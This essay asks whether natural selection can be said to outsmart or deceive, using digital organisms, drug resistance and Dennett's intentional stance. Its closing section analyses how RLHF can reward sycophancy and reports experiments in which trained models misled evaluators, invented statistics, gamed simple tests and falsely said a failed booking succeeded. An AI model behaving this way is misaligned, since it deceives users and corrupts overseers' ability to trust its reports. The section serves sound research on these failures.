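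The best-known account is Charles Ofria's. He was studying how digital organisms, programs that copy themselves, evolve when mutations are frequent, and he wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. According to *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* (2018), a blog summary of the collection of the same name, the system eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates levelled off for a time, then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. The system removed only mutants that replicated quickly during the test, so those that were fast only outside it survived.

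Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those of the main one. The organisms evolved to perform, at random and only some of the time, the tasks that sped up their replication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doing a task doubles the replication rate, and that a mutant does it half the time. Half of these mutants fail the test. The other half leave 1.5 descendants for every one an ordinary organism leaves, and the system tests those descendants only if they mutate again. After one generation the mutant line is at 0.5 × 1.5, or 75%, of the size it would have had without the test or the task. After two it is at about 113%, and after ten it is nearly 29 times as large. Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking replication rates down each lineage and eliminating any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

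Ofria's organisms come closer to outsmarting somebody than the others do, because they behaved differently when he was testing them. But a fixed rule that stops replication on certain inputs is enough to explain this. An organism with that rule doesn't need to know what a test is or what Ofria wanted. If the inputs change, it has no other response, and the lineage has to wait for further mutations. Ofria, by contrast, worked out why his measure had failed and based his later measures on that understanding.

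### One drug and two

A doctor can also plan against blind search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one bacterium in 10⁸ has a mutation that protects it against drug A, and that an infection contains 10¹⁰ bacteria. About 100 of them will resist the drug before the patient takes any. The drug kills the rest, and the survivors multiply.

If drug B is added, and resistance to it is equally rare and requires a separate, independent mutation, the chance that a given bacterium has both mutations is 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻¹⁶. The expected number of such bacteria in the infection is then 10⁻⁶.

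| Treatment | Bacteria facing it | Chance that each one resists | Expected number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 100 |
| B, after A has failed and the survivors have grown back | 10¹⁰, all resistant to A | 10⁻⁸ | 100, resistant to both |
| A and B together | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000001 |

The drugs and mutation rates are the same in both treatments. If the doctor gives A first and switches to B only after A fails, the bacteria need only one mutation at a time, and there are enough of them to make each one almost certain. If she gives both drugs at once, a single mutation is useless. Selection can't preserve a mutation against A on the grounds that it would be useful later in combination with another. The infection would need about 10¹⁶ bacteria, a million times as many, for her to expect even one to survive.

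Her plan can fail if its assumptions are wrong. One mutation might protect against both drugs, for instance by making the cell pump both out. If that mutation also occurred in one bacterium in 10⁸, there would be about 100 survivors again. Or one drug might fail to reach some part of the body, where bacteria resistant to the other could then multiply. But the doctor can think of these possibilities in advance and choose her drugs accordingly.

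Her thinking explains why the treatment works. Whether she has outsmarted the bacteria is less clear, because they weren't thinking, and outsmarting may require an opponent that thinks, just as outrunning requires one that moves.

### Whether evolution learns

The account so far assumes that past selection makes no difference to which mutations arise. Some researchers think this leaves out something important, and that evolution can learn. Dennett (1974) described a close analogy between natural selection and the psychologists' law of effect, according to which animals repeat behaviour that has brought them rewards. Both processes start with more or less random variation and keep what works. If a dog learns in this way, one might think a lineage can too.

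In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant modelled evolution mathematically as a restricted kind of learning, in which the learner finds out how well its rules perform overall but not which cases it got wrong. He showed that such a learner can acquire only some kinds of rule with a population of realistic size in a realistic number of generations.

Suppose there are 20 conditions, each of which independently holds half the time, and an organism should respond only when an odd number of the conditions in a particular set hold. A rule that uses any other set will be right half the time, whether it is wrong about one condition or ten. As with the two drugs, selection struggles because a partly correct rule has no advantage over a worse one, and there are about a million sets to try. A learner who can examine individual cases can usually identify the right set from a few dozen of them by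 simple algebra.

In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) think that evolution may acquire knowledge from past experience and use it to direct future behaviour, through the kind of gradual adjustment that learning theory explains. Past selection affects how organisms develop, which in turn affects what their mutations do.

Suppose an animal runs well only if its left and right legs match. Lengthening both legs takes two mutations at once if separate genes control them, but only one if they share a gene. Selection could favour the shared gene because it prevents mutations from leaving the animal lopsided. When longer legs later become useful, the lineage can get them in a single step. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) describes this kind of advantage as having the right building blocks for a problem, which people get from experience.

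This advantage matters for the two-drug calculation because past selection has turned a two-step problem into a one-step problem. The advantage holds only if new problems resemble old ones. The shared gene would be a hindrance if the animal needed one leg longer than the other. In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Frank (2026) distinguishes solutions that fit only past challenges from solutions that also work on new ones. For example, an animal's nervous system might recognise only the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or it might recognise snakes in general.

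Wilkins (2007), in *Do bacteria think?*, rejected this way of talking before most of these results appeared. If some ants did something that resembled baseball, he wrote, calling it "ant baseball" would be harmless until somebody drew conclusions about the ants from the official rules. A 1990 argument held that populations solve problems and that their evolution is a kind of learning. Wilkins thought this was a fancy way of saying that populations become well adapted and stay so. That objection is weaker against Watson and Szathmáry, because their claim that earlier selection can improve later adaptation says more than that populations are well adapted.

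But even if they are right, natural selection is the process of learning, not the learner. When a student learns French, it is the student who knows more afterwards, not the process. If anything has learned in the example of the legs, it is the lineage, whose members now carry the shared gene.

Learning also isn't the same as being smart. A cat may scrabble at the inside of a box until it happens to hit the latch, and escape faster the next time, but it hasn't outsmarted the person who built the box. Similarly, the shared gene spread because it was useful at the time, not because it would one day make longer legs easier to evolve. A review in The New York Review of Books makes the same point about sex, which sped up evolution but did not arise for that reason.

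Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, doubts that this lack of foresight separates natural selection from intelligent designers as sharply as people suppose. He agrees that selection can only filter the variants that arise, but he asks whether engineers are different in kind, since some of them just adopt whatever solution occurs to them. He adds that hindsight is "the only sort of sight we can ever count on having".

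The doctor's knowledge also comes from the past, as he says, but she used it to compare treatments she had never tried, and she rejected the bad one without giving it to anybody. The chess program similarly rejects moves without playing them. One reader of *Optimisation* suggested that prediction is itself a kind of selection, among hypotheses. Another replied that a predictive process may well contain selection but is defined by having beliefs about the outside world. A process that selects among hypotheses can discard a bad idea with little harm, while natural selection discards a bad variant through the death or infertility of the organisms that carry it.

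The dispute is therefore about whether being smart requires testing possibilities in a model of the world before acting on them, or only improving with experience. If it requires a model, the chess program can outsmart people and natural selection can't. If improving with experience is enough, some lineages are slightly smart, and one of them might occasionally outsmart somebody. The bacteria that survived drug A still wouldn't qualify, because their lineage had learned nothing about the drug. About 100 of the original 10¹⁰ bacteria happened to be resistant.

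## Whether natural selection can be treated as an agent

Dennett says that natural selection comprehends nothing, yet he recommends treating it as a rational agent. These positions are consistent because, for him, treating something as an agent is a method of predicting and explaining what it does, and the method can work on things that have no mind. If it works on natural selection, people who say that evolution tricks or outsmarts somebody may have a better defence than they have had so far.

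### The three stances

Dennett describes three ways to predict what a chess program will do next. In the physical stance, you calculate from the laws of physics what every part of the computer will do. In the design stance, you read the program's code and assume that the machine will run it properly. In the intentional stance, which is the only one a human opponent has time for, you assume that the program wants to win and knows the position, then look for its best move.

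The quicker methods are also riskier. *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, an unpublished draft by the philosopher Christopher von Bülow (2014), describes an archaeologist who digs up the head of a hammer and infers the shape of the handle from the hole. The archaeologist is using the design stance, which goes wrong if the hammer was badly made. The intentional stance goes wrong when the thing being predicted doesn't behave rationally, as when a weak chess program blunders.

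One can take the intentional stance towards anything. In another of von Bülow's examples, an oxygen atom is eager to complete its outer shell of electrons and so grabs two hydrogen atoms. But a chemist could predict the same things about as easily without calling the atom eager. Dennett thinks a stance is justified when it reveals what he calls a real pattern, a regularity that people would otherwise miss. For example, two chess programs may run different code on different machines, and somebody who tracked only their circuits would not notice that both protect their queens. On Dennett's view, anything that people can predict reliably and extensively by taking the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact about whether it does.

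So the question is whether treating natural selection as an agent reveals a real pattern or is as idle as the atom's eagerness.

### Reasons that nobody had

Some ground-nesting birds act as if they had a broken wing when a predator comes near. The predator follows the bird away from the nest, and the bird then flies off. In a 1983 paper from which von Bülow quotes, Dennett writes out the reasoning that would justify this behavior, as if the bird were speaking. The chicks can't defend themselves, and the predator will soon find them unless something distracts it. It would chase her instead, but only if it thought it had a reasonable chance of catching her. It would think so if she seemed unable to fly, so she should pretend that her wing is broken.

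Dennett doesn't think any bird ever went through this reasoning, but the reasoning still explains the display, because birds that deceived predators in this way lost fewer chicks. He calls this a free-floating rationale, a reason that explains a design although nobody ever thought of it. He asks who recognised the reason, if the birds did not, and answers, "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody."

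The second half of that answer seems to contradict the first, but Dennett has a serious argument for continuing to speak of Mother Nature. Cells contain enzymes that remove wrongly placed amino acids. The enzymes react only to certain molecules and don't recognise errors as errors. Yet cells have these enzymes only because what they remove is an error, and a biologist who left this out would miss why the enzymes exist. Dennett concludes that natural selection must have appreciated this reason without representing it.

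Most of this is the distinction between selection of a trait and selection for it, which Sober explained in terms of causes alone. Removing errors helped cells survive, and that is enough to make error removal the reason the enzyme exists. Von Bülow adds that a reason can be real even if nobody has recognized it, as long as some possible agent could. For example, a fallen trunk may be the best place to cross a stream before any animal has seen it.

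The reason for the broken-wing display may belong at least partly to the bird. Okasha describes Carolyn Ristau's research on piping plovers, which adjust the display closely to where an intruder is and how it moves. Ristau argues that the plover's wanting to lead the intruder away best explains this. A plover could want this without any idea of what the intruder believes, so part of the reasoning Dennett describes might be the bird's own and the rest free-floating, belonging to nobody. But if Ristau is right, the desire belongs to the plover, not to natural selection.

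### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), Dennett went further and argued that human thoughts owe their meaning to natural selection. A shopping list is about milk only because somebody uses it as a reminder to buy milk, so philosophers say it has derived intentionality. Many of them think a person's thought about milk has original intentionality, which means it is about milk in its own right. Dennett denied that people have original intentionality.

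Daniel Dennett starts with a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Somebody takes it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin had the same weight and size. In America, the machine's internal state when it accepts a coin means "quarter", and accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake. Once a Panamanian owner has chosen the machine to detect quarter-balboas, the same state means "quarter-balboa", and accepting an American quarter is the mistake. The meaning of the state depends on what somebody selected the machine to do, since nothing inside it has changed.

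Dennett next imagines that you want to live in the twenty-fifth century. You have yourself frozen in a capsule and build a robot to carry it until 2401. Nobody will be there to guide the robot, so it must find its own energy, plan ahead, and bargain with other people's robots. Philosophers who believe in original intentionality would say that the robot's plans have only derived intentionality, because you built it to protect you. But Richard Dawkins describes living things as machines that natural selection has shaped to preserve their genes. If so, Dennett says, people are in the robot's position, and their intentionality derives from natural selection's intentionality, which Dennett calls "just as real".

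John Searle, one of the philosophers Dennett was arguing against, distinguishes three ways of talking about mental states. When a man says he is thirsty, he describes a state he is really in. A French sentence that means "I am thirsty" has meaning only because French speakers give it one. When the man says his lawn is thirsty, he means only that it needs water and behaves in some ways as if it were thirsty. Searle calls the last of these as-if intentionality and says that it isn't a kind of intentionality. If the choices of natural selection are like the lawn's thirst, natural selection has no meaning to pass on.

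Dennett saw the difficulty and asked how the literal could depend on the metaphorical. He accepted that the chain ends in something that represents nothing, because an explanation of how meaning began has to start from something without meaning. That seems right, but it doesn't require natural selection to have any intentionality, just as the first fire didn't have to be lit from another fire. Von Bülow makes the same point when he says that our intentionality could be original in the modest sense that it doesn't come from anything else that has intentionality.

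Natural selection may also not be related to people as an engineer is to a robot. *The biological plausibility of Dennett's position* (Nanay 2006) claims that Dennett's argument rests on a misunderstanding of how natural selection works. An example from Sober (1984) shows one way this could be true. A teacher admits only children who can already read. Her rule explains why every child in the room can read, but not why Sam, one of the pupils, can, since he learned at home. Similarly, natural selection may explain why a population consists of animals with good eyes without explaining why any particular animal has them. An engineer's work, by contrast, clearly does explain why a particular robot has its parts. Philosophers dispute Sober's point, partly because past selection affects which variants later arise.

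Ruth Millikan shares Dennett's respect for natural selection but disagrees with him about meaning. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021), she traces the disagreement to his view that the intentional stance is more basic than the design stance. On his view, people who work out what a wing or a thought is for are interpreting nature as they would interpret a person, and always with some freedom. This would explain why he still talks about Mother Nature after calling her nobody. But von Bülow points out that it also leads to a regress. Any rational agent is itself a sophisticated piece of design, so if design always implied an agent, Mother Nature would need a designer too.

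### Beliefs that do no work

Von Bülow's main objection is that natural selection's supposed beliefs explain nothing. Beliefs are useful in explanations largely because they can be false. If a man drives to a shop that closed down last week, for example, the closure would lead us to expect him to stay at home, so we explain the trip by his belief that the shop is still open.

He tries to find such beliefs in natural selection. Suppose Mother Nature wants the animals in a population to reproduce as successfully as possible. She believes that good eyesight helps them survive and that survival helps them reproduce, so she favours good eyesight. In a cave, she believes that eyes do more harm than good. But her belief about good eyesight could consist only in the fact that animals with better eyesight leave more young. It could be false only if they did so by luck, perhaps because lightning kept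 striking the others. This might happen with a few animals, but hardly with thousands over many generations. Her stable beliefs are therefore practically always true, and we can leave them out, because adding that she believed good eyesight would help tells us nothing beyond the fact that it spread because it helped.

This exaggerates how reliable natural selection is, because in a small population a harmful variant can become universal by chance. According to a formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, the probability that a new mutation in a population of N animals eventually does so is roughly

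(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

where s is the reproductive advantage that each copy gives. Take a harmful mutation with an s of −0.001. Among 100 animals, its chance is about 0.41%, not much below the 0.5% chance of a mutation with no effect. Among 10,000 animals, its chance is less than one in 10²⁰. So in a small population that lasts long enough, slightly harmful variants will sometimes take over, and von Bülow is wrong if he means that everything which becomes universal was useful.

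But this doesn't help Dennett. The man drove to the shop because he believed it was open, whereas the harmful variant spread by chance. Saying that Mother Nature mistakenly believed the variant was useful would conceal the role of chance.

A changed environment looks like a better case of false belief. Snowshoe hares turn white in autumn and brown in spring, timing the change mainly by day length. Where the snow now melts earlier, white hares stand out against bare ground. One might say that Mother Nature still believes the snow will last until April. This belief would be false, stable and common to many animals, and it would not be due to luck.

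Von Bülow could answer that the hares turn brown in April because the snow used to last until then, so a past fact explains the timing without any belief. But a past fact also explains the man's trip, since the shop used to be open. Unlike natural selection, the man has something in him now that carries the past forward and guides what he does. The hares have something similar in the genes that control their change of coat, so they may be out of date. Natural selection is not, because it depends only on which hares are surviving now and already favours any that turn brown earlier.

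Von Bülow also rejects the design stance for natural selection. An archaeologist can infer a handle from a hammer's head because somebody made them to fit each other, but nobody could infer from an animal's mutation rate how cold its winters are. He proposes a simpler "selection stance", which assumes only that some process keeps filtering things for a certain quality, so that quality increases in the long run. For natural selection, the quality is success in reproducing. The stance also applies to learning by reward and to computer programs that people evolve to solve problems.

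The selection stance doesn't predict much by itself. To predict that ground-nesting birds will evolve a broken-wing display, we have to know that predators chase easy prey, and von Bülow admits that this may require the design stance or even the intentional stance. But we take those stances towards birds and predators, not natural selection. He describes his arguments as persuasive rather than compelling, and he isn't sure the selection stance is a stance in Dennett's sense. Still, he seems right that it keeps the pattern Dennett cares about without positing an agent.

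### One agent with opposed aims

Natural selection makes foxes better at catching hares and hares better at escaping from foxes. If a single agent is responsible for both, its aims seem to conflict. A single agent can sometimes have a good reason to work on both sides. A lock company, for example, may pay people to pick its locks because it wants better locks, and it will stop paying them once the locks are good enough. It is hard to think of anything natural selection could want from foxes and hares together. Von Bülow suggests that Mother Nature might just like complexity, but he doesn't find this convincing or useful.

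He thinks it more promising to treat selection within one population as the agent, so that one Mother Nature looks after the hares and another the foxes. But the conflict can also occur within one population. Okasha describes a variant of the X chromosome in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Normally, some of a male's sperm carry his X chromosome and others carry his Y. Genes on this variant disrupt sperm production, so that the male produces far fewer sperm and none carry a Y.

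In an example with invented numbers, an ordinary male has 100 offspring and a male with this variant has 70. The ordinary male passes his X chromosome to 50 offspring, while the other male passes his to all 70, so the variant spreads. But each male passes any given gene on his other chromosomes to only half his offspring, 50 for the ordinary male and 35 for the other. Selection therefore favours both the X variant and genes on other chromosomes that suppress its effect. If selection is treated as an agent, nobody can say which of these it wants for the flies.

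Okasha uses the example to show when we can treat an *organism* as an agent. He thinks this requires what he calls unity of purpose. A person's goals have to fit together reasonably well, and his actions have to tend to further them. Otherwise we can't say what he is trying to do. For an animal, the equivalent is that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single goal, its own fitness. A fly with the X variant partly fails this condition. So does the ant that forages for its colony during the day but has a parasite that makes it climb a blade of grass in the evening, where a sheep may eat it. Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any of her pups that lack it. The gene could spread, but it would make no sense to explain the killings by what the mouse wants.

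Such failures are exceptions, because most organisms have ways of suppressing conflict among their genes. In the usual process for making sperm and eggs, for example, both copies of a gene have an equal chance of being passed on, so neither can gain at the expense of the other. This is why Okasha thinks describing an animal as an agent usually captures a real pattern. Nothing similar reconciles the interests of foxes and hares, so his condition helps explain why one might regard an animal, but not natural selection, as an agent.

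According to Veit, Okasha's own reason for avoiding talk of selection as an agent is that it wrongly suggests evolution is heading towards ever higher fitness and perfect organisms. The earlier example of aggressive and peaceful birds shows why this is wrong. When the population settled with a quarter of the birds aggressive, a bird got 0.375 of the resource's value per contest on average, compared with 0.5 if all the birds were peaceful. An agent who wanted the birds to do well would keep them all peaceful, but under selection aggression spreads, because a single aggressive bird among peaceful ones does better than they do.

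### Whether the language is useful

Veit defines agential thinking as modelling something as if it made choices to reach a goal. He is more interested in whether describing the thing as an agent helps biologists do better work than in whether it really is one, and he accuses Dennett of assuming that the description helps.

His first evidence comes from psychology. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and viewers readily described the shapes as having intentions and goals. So the ease of imagining Mother Nature's plans is poor evidence that they reveal a real pattern.

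Veit also gives a case of the kind Dennett had asked for, in which such thinking may have misled biologists. When the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grows in a beaker of broth, some cells mutate to produce a glue and form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants then stop making glue but still use the oxygen, and the mat collapses when there are too many of them. Biologists called these mutants cheats, and it was natural to assume that groups would do better without them. In 2010 Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that cells which leave a doomed mat could serve as its seeds and start new mats elsewhere. Katrin Hammerschmidt, Rainey and colleagues tested this in 2014 and found that groups became fitter when their life cycle used the cheats than when it removed them.

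Veit thinks the word "cheat" made Rainey's idea harder to come up with. The biologist Corina Tarnita recommends saying "producers" and "non-producers" instead. But it isn't clear how much agential thinking contributed to this difficulty. Someone who called the cells "colonists" would also have treated them as agents, and might have thought of the idea sooner. Veit himself asks whether the mistake was to treat these cells as cheats or to think in terms of agents at all.

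The cheats are products of selection, so the example is a warning about the kind of agential thinking that Okasha accepts. Veit allows that such thinking often works for organisms, but he suspects that it works when biologists already know what selection is acting on, in which case it may only be a convenient summary of what they know. He concludes that thinking in terms of agents is not always helpful and, contrary to Dennett, not indispensable.

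### Two formal tests of agency

Usefulness is hard to measure, and some computer scientists have looked for a more precise test. Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's contrast into a comparison of two hypotheses. If a system is a device, one describes it directly by which outputs it gives for which inputs. If it is an agent, one describes it by a goal and assumes that it pursues the goal well. The probability that it is an agent, given its behaviour, then follows from Bayes' rule:

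P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) P(agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) P(agent) + P(behaviour | device) P(device)]

The vendors who sold goods to a customer with circular preferences are a simple example. With three goods, each vendor had eight possible rules. Suppose we see a vendor use the one rule that always makes a sale. If he is a device and all the rules are equally likely, the probability of that behaviour is 1/8. If he is an agent with ten equally likely possible goals, and only the goal of taking as much money as possible leads to that rule, the probability is 1/10. If we initially thought the two equally likely, we should now think it about 44% likely that he is an agent.

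With ten goods and still two offers for each, there would be 1,024 possible rules. The same calculation makes it 99% likely that the vendor is an agent. But he might be following a list that he copied from somebody else, without knowing what it is for. The test looks only at behaviour, so a fixed product of selection can pass it easily if its behaviour is complicated and its apparent goal is simple. (These numbers treat all rules as equally likely. A fuller version would give simple rules a higher probability, which helps the device hypothesis.)

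Natural selection itself does much worse on this test. In the simplest models, a short rule gives each variant's share of the next generation, which is its current share multiplied by its rate of reproduction and divided by the average rate. An agent who wanted the population to reproduce as well as possible would often do something else, as the aggressive birds show. One could invent a stranger goal that fitted the results, but it would be less probable to begin with and would predict nothing that the rule doesn't.

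Biologists could predict that fish in a dark cave will lose their eyes by asking what would benefit the fish, without mentioning a designer. Dennett might object that biologists rarely know the rates of reproduction, so they make this prediction by asking what a sensible designer would do. This is a fair point about how people make predictions, but they are really asking what would benefit the fish.

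*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a different criterion. Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. If a house were rewired so that the thermostat's "on" signal started a cooler instead of a heater, a person working the switch by hand would soon stop turning it on when the room was cold. An ordinary thermostat would keep signalling "on" and make the room colder, so it fails the test.

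We can apply the test to the vendors by imagining that the customers' preferences were reversed. The vendor who understands her customer would change her offers, and a vendor with a copied rule would not. For the copying process, the result depends on when the reversal happens. If the preferences had been reversed before the first round, the opposite rule would have won, so the population of vendors would have behaved differently. After the first round, a reversal would change nothing until somebody miscopied a rule.

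| System | Agent or device, by its behaviour | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|
| The copying process | Device | The copying itself would not, but the population of vendors would while its rules still varied |
| A vendor with a copied rule | Unclear with three goods, agent with ten | No |
| The vendor who understands | The same, if she makes the same offers | Yes |

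Natural selection gets the same result as the copying process. If white fur made hares more visible in winter, they would not have evolved to turn white. In this respect a population of hares responds to what its traits achieve, unlike a river, whose water runs downhill whatever lies at the bottom. This is probably the best support a formal test gives to Dennett's idea that natural selection is sensitive to reasons. But only the population would be different, because selection would still increase the share of whatever reproduces more. The test also requires no foresight or idea of the result, so a population can pass it without intending anything.

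Psychologists use a similar test on individual animals. Okasha describes Anthony Dickinson's two criteria for telling goal-directed action from habit. The animal should stop an action when it no longer wants the result, and it should be able to learn that the result now depends on a different action. Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria. Okasha thinks the second is too strict, because an animal could act on simple desires without being able to learn what causes what.

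One could apply the second criterion to Ristau's plovers by sending them an intruder that never follows the broken-wing display but always retreats when the bird does something else. If a plover learned to do that instead, we would have good reason to think it wants the intruder gone. If it kept feigning a broken wing, it might still want that, but we would have less reason to think so, and Dennett's free-floating rationale would explain the display just as well.

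## Whether gradient descent exploits the people whose judgements train it

Engineers often train a language model on people's approval of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters' habits of judgement then affect which answers become common, much as female frogs' hearing affects which calls become common. This can make a model more misleading, as a single update shows, even though the calculation doesn't refer to anyone's beliefs.

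### One update

Suppose a model answers a certain question in one of two ways. It gives a sound answer, which raters approve 60% of the time, or a persuasive wrong one, which they approve 70% of the time. One parameter, θ, sets the probability p of the wrong answer through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which turns any number into a probability. The expected approval is

0.7p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.1p

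and its slope with respect to θ is

p(1 − p) × 0.1

When θ is 0, p is 0.5 and the slope is 0.025. If each update adds the slope to θ, the first one raises θ to 0.025 and p to about 0.506. Later updates go the same way, because the slope is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1. (This is gradient ascent on approval, which is the same thing as gradient descent on its negative.)

The raters' mistake enters the formula only through the number 0.1. The update would be identical if they had preferred the wrong answer for its neater layout, without believing it.

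In practice nobody knows the 60% and 70% approval rates, so training has to estimate the slope by trial. The model gives the wrong answer with probability p and the sound one otherwise, and a rater approves or doesn't. In the simplest method, approval of a wrong answer adds 1 − p to θ, approval of a sound one subtracts p, and disapproval changes nothing. At p = 0.5 the average change is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, which is again 0.025. Many single updates favour the sound answer, so the drift towards the wrong one shows only over a long run.

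Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result about how training changes sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They assume that training finds the best compromise between earning a high reward and staying close to the original model. Training then multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. When β is small, the probability of agreeing with the user rises from its original value p by about β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting). A model that almost never agreed with the mistake before training barely changes, because p(1 − p) is close to zero.

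Strong training can have the opposite effect from weak training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every correction gets a reward of 1, while one flattering answer in a hundred gets 10 and the rest get 0. Flattering answers average only 0.1, so weak training makes them rarer. At β = 1, however, the average multiplier is about 221 for flattering answers and 2.7 for corrections, so flattery becomes far more common.

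### Gradient descent and natural selection

If β increases gradually in that model, each answer's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the difference between the answer's reward and the average reward. Biologists call this the replicator equation, with variants in place of answers and reproductive success in place of reward. For the two answers above, p grows at the rate 0.1p(1 − p).

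Plain gradient descent does not follow the replicator equation. It changes θ by 0.1p(1 − p), and a small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p grows at the rate 0.1p²(1 − p)². A variant called the natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's answers rather than its parameters. This removes one factor of p(1 − p) and gives the replicator equation exactly. The two rates differ by the largest factor when one of the answers is rare.

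| Rise in the share of wrong answers | Updates needed, natural gradient | Updates needed, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 50% | 46 | about 1,080 |
| From 50% to 90% | 22 | about 130 |
| From 90% to 99% | 24 | about 950 |

The mathematical likeness to natural selection is real, but it depends on the training method. Some differences remain whatever the method. Engineers usually adjust a single model, not a population, and the gradient gives a useful direction for every weight at once, while mutations arise regardless of their usefulness. Chance still plays a part, since the model has to try an answer before anybody can approve it. Training also has designers, who choose the raters and the score, decide when to stop, and can throw the result away.

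Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, has a deeper objection to the comparison. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues against people who expect a sudden leap in AI abilities because human abilities leapt ahead after a slow evolution. Natural selection adjusts minds indirectly, by changing genes that influence how a brain grows and what it finds rewarding. The brain then does most of its learning within a lifetime, and much of that learning is lost at death unless other people have picked it up. Gradient descent directly adjusts the network that gives the answers, with no such loss between updates. Pope concludes that training resembles a person's learning much more than it resembles the evolution of a species.

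One reply is that the comparison with natural selection can still serve as an existence proof. Natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception, so a process that favours one thing can produce something that pursues another. Pope's argument doesn't refute that example, but it weakens any inference about how often the same thing will happen in training.

Pope's objection matters less for the question of intent, because learning by reward can be as blind as evolution. If he is right, a model's habit of flattering people is more like a dog's whining, learned because it gets the dog fed, than like the firefly's flash. The whining also has a function on Garson's theory.

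### Functions of trained weights

Garson's theory requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Individual weights don't seem to form such a population. Training changes their values but normally leaves all of them in place, so no weight outlasts another.

A model's tendencies to give particular answers are better candidates. The probabilities of the sound answer and the wrong one add up to one, so either can become more common only if the other becomes less common. A dog's whining competes in the same way with the other things the dog might do at the kitchen door. If this competition is enough for the whining to have a function, it seems to be enough for the answer to have one too.

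One objection is that the tendencies aren't separate, because the same weights produce both. An update after one question also changes the answers to thousands of others, including answers the model has never given, and past success can't explain why those persist. The objection seems right, but it limits the claim more than it refutes it. A general tendency to agree with people may have a function because agreeing has often won approval, even if a particular flattering sentence is new. The case for a function is weaker when engineers train a network to match answers they already have, as in predicting the next word of a text, because the network can then learn an answer without first producing it and having it succeed.

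The designers' purposes could supply functions without any selection, as a toolmaker's purpose does for a hammer, but these would differ from the functions that selection supplies. The engineers wanted correct and helpful answers, so a persuasive wrong answer is a malfunction by their standard, even though it does what led selection to make such answers common. Both can be true, in the same way that a salesman paid on commission can pick up a habit that his employer never wanted.

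Unlike natural selection, gradient descent has a function. Engineers use it because it reduces a measured error. But reducing an error is not the same as misleading people, even when the error depends on their approval.

A tendency that wins approval has the function of misleading people only if it won that approval *because* it misled them, and we need experiments to find out whether it did.

### Experiments on approval

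In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training makes models better at convincing people when the models are wrong. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave 35 freelancers three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Training barely improved the models' correctness, but the evaluators approved of their work more often, and of wrong work much more often.

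| What the training rewarded | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: predicted judgements of people doing the same task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers: predicted preferences of chatbot users in general | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

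The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending longer on them and writing more tests. The trained models had learned to invent statistics, argue consistently for a wrong answer, and write tangled programs that passed simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before this training.

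As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a score that rewarded them for actually being correct. When those models were wrong, they misled people far less often. Since changing what the training rewarded removed most of the effect, the flaws in the original score made the models misleading, not training as such.

It doesn't quite follow that misleading people was the function of their answers, because no evaluator read anything during training. In the programming experiment, training favoured programs that passed two simple tests, and fooling students was a by-product, as a heart's thumping is a by-product of its pumping. Misleading people comes closer to being the function in the reading experiments, where the score came from a network trained on people's earlier judgements. That score rewarded features that had once won people's approval, in some cases presumably by misleading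 them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant on feedback from users simulated by language models. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant reported the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another task, simulated users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and only some of them liked being encouraged to give in. Even when those users made up only 2% of the total, the assistant learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

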